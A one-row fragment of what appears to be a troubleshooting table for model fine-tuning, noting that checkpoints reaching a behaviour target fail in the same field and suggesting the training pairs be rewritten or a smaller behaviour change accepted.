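| Every checkpoint that reaches the behaviour target fails in the same field | Rewrite the pairs, or accept a smaller change in behaviour |
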